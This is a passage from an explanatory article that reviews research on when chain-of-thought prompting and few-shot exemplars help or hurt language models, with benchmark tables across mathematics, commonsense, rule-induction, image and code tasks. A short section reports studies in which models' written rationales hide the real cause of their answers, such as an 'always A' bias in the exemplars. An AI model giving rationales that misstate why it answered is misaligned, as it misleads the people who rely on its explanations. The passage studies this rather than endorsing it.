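The gains were larger for models without built-in reasoning, at 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the instruction made some of these models less consistent. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions a model got right in all 25 runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro did 17.2% worse with the instruction. A small drop in accuracy can lower this measure sharply. If the chance of a right answer falls from 100% to 98%, average accuracy barely changes, but the chance of 25 right answers in a row falls to 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

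When asked the question with no instruction about reasoning or format, many of the ordinary models still wrote a short rationale. A prompt that forbids explanation gives these models a lower baseline than most users would see, so comparing chain-of-thought prompting with it exaggerates the benefit.

### Where exemplars remain standard

Developers still routinely test base models with exemplars. Cheng and colleagues left base models out of their tests because the outputs were often repetitive or didn't follow the instruction.

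In the technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex tests its new base model with five exemplars on most benchmarks. The exemplars include reasoning for exams, mathematics and hard programming problems. On 500 problems selected from MATH, the model scores 91.1% with long reasoning in the exemplars. Four other recent base models score between 60.2% and 84.8% with the same method.

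Those scores depend partly on the length of the exemplar rationales. Yandex varied this length for several base models and found that longer rationales generally raised accuracy on the MATH problems, though not equally for every model. Long traces had the opposite effect on reasoning models. A base model may be able to reason but have no indication of how much reasoning the user wants, which a long exemplar can provide. Yandex chose exemplars that worked well for several models, so that the comparison would not favour one of them.

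On the hardest problems, Yandex drops the examples because they can limit how long the model reasons. Base models respond differently on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Base model | One exemplar with reasoning | No exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's Alice AI Foundation | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
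| Nemotron 3 Super | 50.4 | 34.7 |

The decoding settings also differed, with greedy decoding in the first column and random sampling in the second, so the exemplar may not account for the whole gap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base depends on exemplars even more than Nemotron. It scored 80.7% on the MATH problems with exemplars but close to zero on the zero-shot reasoning tests with every setting Yandex tried.

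Without exemplars, base models often make format errors and their results vary from one attempt to the next. Yandex therefore uses pass@k for its hardest tests, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Yandex's score of 96.7% on the 2026 AIME problems is a pass@32 score, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is correct. A problem that the model solves only one time in ten has a 97% chance of passing this way, so the score doesn't measure how often the model succeeds on a single attempt.

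These models are also hard to classify as either base models or reasoning models. Yandex's training ended with a stage of 280 billion tokens devoted to reasoning and tool use. Such a base model has already been trained on many reasoning traces, which probably explains why it can solve competition problems without an exemplar.

### What developers recommend

OpenAI advised users of its o-series reasoning models to leave out "think step by step" because the models already reason by default, according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. It also recommended starting without examples and adding them only if needed. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that these models "often don't need few-shot examples to produce good results". In the advice he quotes, examples are an option for users with more complex requirements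 for the output. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that exemplars are still useful for showing a format.

According to *From Harm to Help*, DeepSeek warned that the usual few-shot prompts might lower its reasoning models' scores, so it tested them without examples.

OpenAI's later guidance extends the same principle from examples to instructions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises users to describe the result they want and how to judge it, and to avoid step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". In its guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells developers to choose the model's reasoning effort deliberately through a setting in OpenAI's software, which lets them control how much the model reasons without mentioning it in the prompt.

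Prompts matter more when a model's built-in reasoning is off. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* describes a mode in which GPT-5.1 produces no reasoning tokens and behaves more like an older model. OpenAI says users can still get more careful reasoning in this mode by asking for it, for example by telling the model to plan before it calls a tool. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide, reasoning models generate their own chain of thought, while the company's other GPT models benefit from more explicit instructions about how to do a task.

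## Tasks on which step-by-step prompting fails

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where written-out steps help most. They make little difference on questions of everyday knowledge, and they can lower accuracy when a model has to work out a rule from the examples in its prompt.

### Gains by type of task

Sprague and colleagues first searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 separate comparisons. If a paper tried several versions of a prompt, with or without exemplars, they used the best chain-of-thought version and the best direct-answer version.

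Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with step-by-step prompting and 56.1% without it. Some of those that did improve involved calculation that wasn't obvious. One navigation task, for instance, depends mainly on counting the steps walked.

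They then ran their own tests of 14 instruction-tuned models on 20 datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent without exemplars. "Soft reasoning" covers questions that need several everyday inferences, such as who committed the murder in a story. The last column is the gain divided by the error rate for direct answering, since a model that already gets 75% right has less room to improve.

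| Type of task | Direct answering | With steps | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 | 36% |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 | 20% |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 | 16% |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 | 4% |

Lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the small gains on commonsense questions. A typical question asks which part of a river could fill an upright cup when the weather is sunny. The answer, a waterfall, requires no calculation.

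Averages hide some variation between models. On soft reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 8 points from writing steps, while Qwen 2 7B lost 5.

An appendix gives results for ten of the models with few-shot prompts, whose exemplars contained only answers in one condition and included rationales in the other. The averages over those ten models follow much the same pattern. ContextHub tests formal logic, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

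| Test | Answer-only exemplars | Rationale exemplars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.4 | 81.3 | 54.9 |
| MATH | 18.6 | 45.8 | 27.2 |
| ContextHub, harder deductions | 42.3 | 66.5 | 24.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.2 | 50.0 | 8.8 |
| StrategyQA | 70.3 | 75.7 | 5.4 |
| MMLU | 70.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |

Half of the StrategyQA gain comes from one old model, Llama 2 7B, which scored 30.9% with answer-only exemplars. That is well below chance, so the model probably had trouble with the format. The other nine models gained about 3 points on average.

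### The equals sign

MMLU mixes 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, so it is hard to tell from an average gain which questions benefit from step-by-step prompting. Sprague and colleagues found that they could predict this by checking whether the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. A classifier they had trained on the words of the questions and outputs did no better.

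"To CoT or Not to CoT?" reports that as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on MMLU comes from questions with an equals sign. The share varied widely by model. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o and only 10% for Llama 2 7B. Averaged over the 14 models, these questions made up 10% of the test and supplied 57% of the gain. Writing steps raised accuracy by about 21 points on them and by less than 2 on the rest. On MMLU-Pro, which involves far more calculation, questions with an equals sign supplied 89% of the gain.

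The broad claim holds up, but "almost no benefit without an equals sign" is true of only some models. The rule is also less useful for choosing a prompt than it looks, because the equals sign often appears only in the rationale. In those cases, the user can't use the rule to tell whether the steps are worthwhile until the model has generated them.

### Planning and carrying out

Solving a word problem means deciding what to calculate and then calculating it. To see which part benefits from written steps, Sprague and colleagues had models write a short Python program for each problem. The model then gave the answer at once in one condition and worked through the program step by step in another. In a third, a Python interpreter ran the program. The table gives accuracy in percent, all with few-shot prompts. GSM8K-Hard has the same problems as GSM8K but with larger numbers.

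| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-Hard | GPT-4o mini, GSM8K | GPT-4o mini, GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1 | 4.4 | 32.8 | 12.3 |
| Program, then direct answer | 19.6 | 5.5 | 39.3 | 17.4 |
| Program, then steps | 78.7 | 32.4 | 92.0 | 51.5 |
| Ordinary rationale | 86.4 | 32.4 | 94.2 | 52.2 |
| Program, run by an interpreter | 80.3 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 70.4 |

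A plan alone did not improve Llama's score and raised GPT-4o mini's by about 5 to 7 points. Nearly all the improvement came when the model could write down intermediate results. This fits the earlier finding that Codex did badly when it had to write a program and then state the answer without running the program.

This explanation also accounts fairly well for which tasks benefit from step-by-step prompting. Most commonsense questions involve no long calculation. StrategyQA questions do have several steps, but each is easy, so keeping track of them isn't the hard part. When a calculation is long and the numbers are large, an interpreter does it better than the model. But with the original GSM8K numbers, ordinary rationales did slightly better than programs for both of these models.

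### Rules the model has to infer

In all the tasks above, a model that has seen enough mathematics or logic already knows the rules. The picture changes when the rule is new and the exemplars are the only evidence for it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine datasets of this kind, 8,594 problems in all. In one dataset, each exemplar pairs two lists of numbers:

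- 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 becomes 41, 0, 89
- 43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 becomes 22
- 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 becomes 53, 73

The rule is to keep everything after the first zero. Other datasets contain coloured grids that change according to a pattern (the ARC puzzles) or sentences in an invented language to translate.

The exemplars contained no rationales in any condition. In one condition the model was told to answer without explanation, and in another it was told to reason first. Direct answering scored 5.1 points higher on average, roughly 30% against 25%. More elaborate prompts did even worse. One that alternates thoughts with actions scored 8.0 points below direct answering, and one that has the model imagine three experts discussing the problem scored 9.6 points below.

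The loss was largest on grids and other abstract symbols. On MiniARC, a set of small grid puzzles, step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4o's score from 22.2% to 16.1% and Qwen2.5 72B's from 23.5% to 7.4%. Larger models sometimes scored about the same with and without it, but it raised scores in very few cases. On the two datasets where the number of exemplars could vary, the loss grew as that number rose from 3 to 15.

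Sprague and colleagues found large gains on symbolic tasks, but those tasks mostly require a model to apply rules it knows or can read in the question. Here the model has to discover the rule, and writing steps helps much less with that.

The earlier GSM8K results did not include the mixed case, in which a model reasons after answer-only exemplars (S′_A). This study includes it and compares it with direct answering (S_A). A model could hardly guess these rules without exemplars, so S₀ and S′₀ should both be close to zero. The interaction between exemplars and written steps is then roughly S′_A − S_A, or about −5 points.

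### Why reasoning got in the way

Zheng and colleagues tested several explanations. The simplest is that a rationale puts a few hundred tokens between the exemplars and the answer, which may make the exemplars harder to use. To test this, they had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, which added text without any reasoning. Accuracy generally fell as this text got longer, up to about 1,200 tokens.

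In the next test, the models saw the real rationales before the exemplars, with any final answers removed, and then answered directly. They did better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning but worse than when they answered directly with no rationale. The distance that a rationale puts between the exemplars and the answer therefore explains only part of the drop in performance. On MiniARC and one of the language datasets, models did better after reciting poetry than after reasoning about the problem, which suggests that the content of the rationales misled them.

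By contrast, Greenblatt found that filler before the answer raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, but with a different model and different tasks. A competition problem gives the model everything it needs in one place, while the evidence for a hidden rule is spread over all the exemplars. I doubt the distance effect is the same size in models that handle long prompts better, but nobody seems to have repeated the sonnet test on them.

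The researchers used two of the datasets to test finding a rule separately from applying it. In one test, models wrote down the rule that the exemplars implied. In the other, they were given the true rule and applied it to a new input. They were consistently worse at finding the rule. On MiniSCAN, a dataset of invented words, models both found and applied the rule on only 5.3% of problems, yet with step-by-step prompting they answered 16.7% correctly, so many of the correct answers followed a wrong rule.

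On a list problem like the ones above, Llama 3.1 405B gave a correct answer that did not follow from its rationale or its program. The input was 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93. The rationale described a rule about numbers that are larger than their neighbours, and the model's program for that rule produces 89, 21, 53, 40. The model then gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can pick up the pattern without putting it into words, as it does when it answers directly, and that a bad rationale interferes with this. As evidence, they compared two groups of problems that step-by-step prompting got right. In the first group, the stated rule was wrong but direct answering also succeeded. In the second, the stated rule was right and direct answering failed. The first group was 7.5 times as large as the second on the list problems and 3.6 times as large on MiniSCAN.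 This is suggestive, but direct answering was a separate run, so its success shows only that the model could have reached the answer that way.

The exemplars had no rationales, so the study's results are not evidence against few-shot chain-of-thought. A rationale that showed how to compare the exemplars and test a guess might have helped. The models are also old. Three early reasoning models did no better on average than direct answering. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 26.8% across three datasets, against 26.5% for direct answers from DeepSeek-V3, and used far more tokens. Later reasoning models, which can propose a rule, check it and try another, do well on ARC puzzles, so they have largely overcome this weakness on at least one of the nine datasets.

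Deliberation can harm people's performance on some tasks, such as recognizing a face. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested models on tasks of this kind from psychology, including face recognition, and found that deliberation harmed their performance on some but not on others. Reasoning models have similar problems. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer deliberation to failure on questions about what other people believe, and *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helps with social intentions but can hurt on simple physics.

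### Explanations of a text

Exemplars with good rationales can also fail. In Ye and Durrett's early study of reading tasks, described above, explaining before answering helped text-davinci-002 but sometimes lowered the accuracy of weaker models.

Newer models make better use of such exemplars. Sprague and colleagues' few-shot tests include MuSR, a set of puzzles hidden in long stories. In one part, the model must assign people to jobs based on their skills and how well they get along. Each few-shot prompt had a single exemplar. The table gives percent accuracy for four of the models.

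| Model | No exemplar, direct | No exemplar, steps | Exemplar with answer only | Exemplar with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.2 | 48.8 | 54.4 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.8 | 65.2 | 63.6 | 89.2 |
| Phi-3 Small | 61.6 | 47.2 | 46.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 49.6 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 34.0 |

For Gemini and Llama, neither an exemplar nor written steps helped alone, but one exemplar with written steps added more than 20 points. Sprague and colleagues think the last step of the task, turning judgements about people into a choice, is hard to understand from the instructions but clear from an example. This was the only dataset on which written steps began to help once the prompt had exemplars. Qwen 2 7B lost accuracy even with exemplars, so written steps can still hurt small models.

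### Larger planning problems

A rationale can also teach a procedure that works only on problems like those in the prompt. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with block-stacking puzzles. Exemplars helped when they closely matched the type of problem, but the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the exemplars.

Wei and colleagues had seen a milder form of this on the last-letter task, where accuracy fell when the names were longer than those in the exemplars. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, that is 77% for 5 steps and 36% for 20. Any model that makes occasional mistakes will therefore be less accurate on longer plans. Its accuracy would fall at about this rate if it had learned the general procedure, and faster if it had copied a pattern.

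Sprague and colleagues left long-range planning out of their main tests, so those tests don't show whether this result holds for the newer models they tested. The result may not apply to reasoning models, because they work out their own procedure and can correct a mistake before it affects the rest of the plan.

### Exemplars whose answer is always A

Exemplars can mislead a model even when every rationale in them is sound. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in multiple-choice exemplars so that the correct one was always A. This biased models towards A on new questions. The rationales the models generated gave other reasons for A and did not mention the pattern.

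Unlike the failures above, this one is not visible in the rationale. It is easy to prevent by shuffling the options in the exemplars.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a related result for a recent small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 questions about moral judgements. The prompt contained a cue rather than a pattern in the exemplars. The researchers measured how much each step of the reasoning changed the probability that the model would reach its answer. With a cue in the prompt, most rationales had no step that changed this probability much, as if the answer had been fixed before the reasoning began. This is evidence that rationales can still have little effect on the answer in a model trained to reason, though it doesn't show that larger models would be misled by exemplars that always answer A.

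### When the prompt already states the rules

Exemplars can lower accuracy even on very easy tasks. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) described penalty shootouts to 14 models and asked who won. Some games had ordinary rules and others had odd ones, such as a point for each miss. The prompt always stated the rules and told the model to work out its reasoning. Average accuracy was 94.6% without exemplars and 81.8% with three solved games in the prompt.

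Part of that drop comes from how the questions were chosen. The games in the few-shot prompts, including the one to be solved, came from the half that was hardest for models without exemplars. Even if all the earlier errors fell in that half, accuracy there without exemplars would have been about 89%, which leaves a loss of at least 7 points to attribute to the exemplars.

Accuracy on ordinary football fell by almost as much, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the odd rules were not the main cause. The exemplars may have discouraged reasoning. Albright and colleagues describe them as correct question-answer pairs, and if the answers came without reasoning, the exemplars conflicted with the instruction to reason. The two reasoning models, which had scored 100% on every version, lost only 1 to 9 points.

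### Images and code

Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) report in *FEWMMBENCH* that including rationales in exemplars lowered accuracy for all the models they tested. They gave 26 open models, with up to 9 billion parameters each, questions about pictures, such as how many objects a photo shows or which one is on the left. They chose exemplars similar to each question.

The paper's own table is less clear-cut. With four exemplars, adding rationales lowered accuracy for 16 models and raised it for 10, and the average loss was 0.4 points. Going from four rationale exemplars to eight lowered accuracy for 25 of the 26 models, by 5.2 points on average, and one InternVL2.5 model fell from 70.1% to 46.0%. The models may have been too small to handle the long prompts.

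Faulty exemplars could also explain the failure. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rationales, and three people who checked 450 of them found that only 82.2% had correct answers. Dogan and colleagues consider this good enough to rule out the exemplars as the cause, but an error rate of nearly one in five is high. Even a perfect rationale might not help much here, since counting the objects in a photo depends more on seeing them than on step-by-step reasoning.

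In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) added "Think step by step" to programming problems, with no exemplars. The table shows the percentage of 164 Python problems that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models solved.

| Model | Direct | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 9.8 | 23.2 |
| 7B base | 17.7 | 34.1 |
| 14B base | 15.9 | 44.5 |
| 1.5B instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 |
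| 7B instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 |

The instruction lowered the smallest tuned model's accuracy by 15 points, while the changes for the two larger tuned models were too small to be significant. A limit of 512 output tokens explains some of the drop. The small tuned model wrote about 110 more tokens when it reasoned, and the share of its programs that the limit cut off rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. But accuracy also fell among the programs it finished, from 66.7% to 52.3%.

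The base models' gains may have little to do with reasoning. The instruction cut the 1.5B base model's average output from 317 tokens to 253 and the share of outputs that hit the limit from 48% to 38%, so it seems to have helped the model finish its programs. With the direct prompt, the 14B base model scored 15.9% and its tuned version 84.1%, which also suggests that this prompt was a poor way to get code out of a base model. Two small DeepSeek models showed no significant effect, so the result for one family of code models does not predict the result for another, even at the same size.
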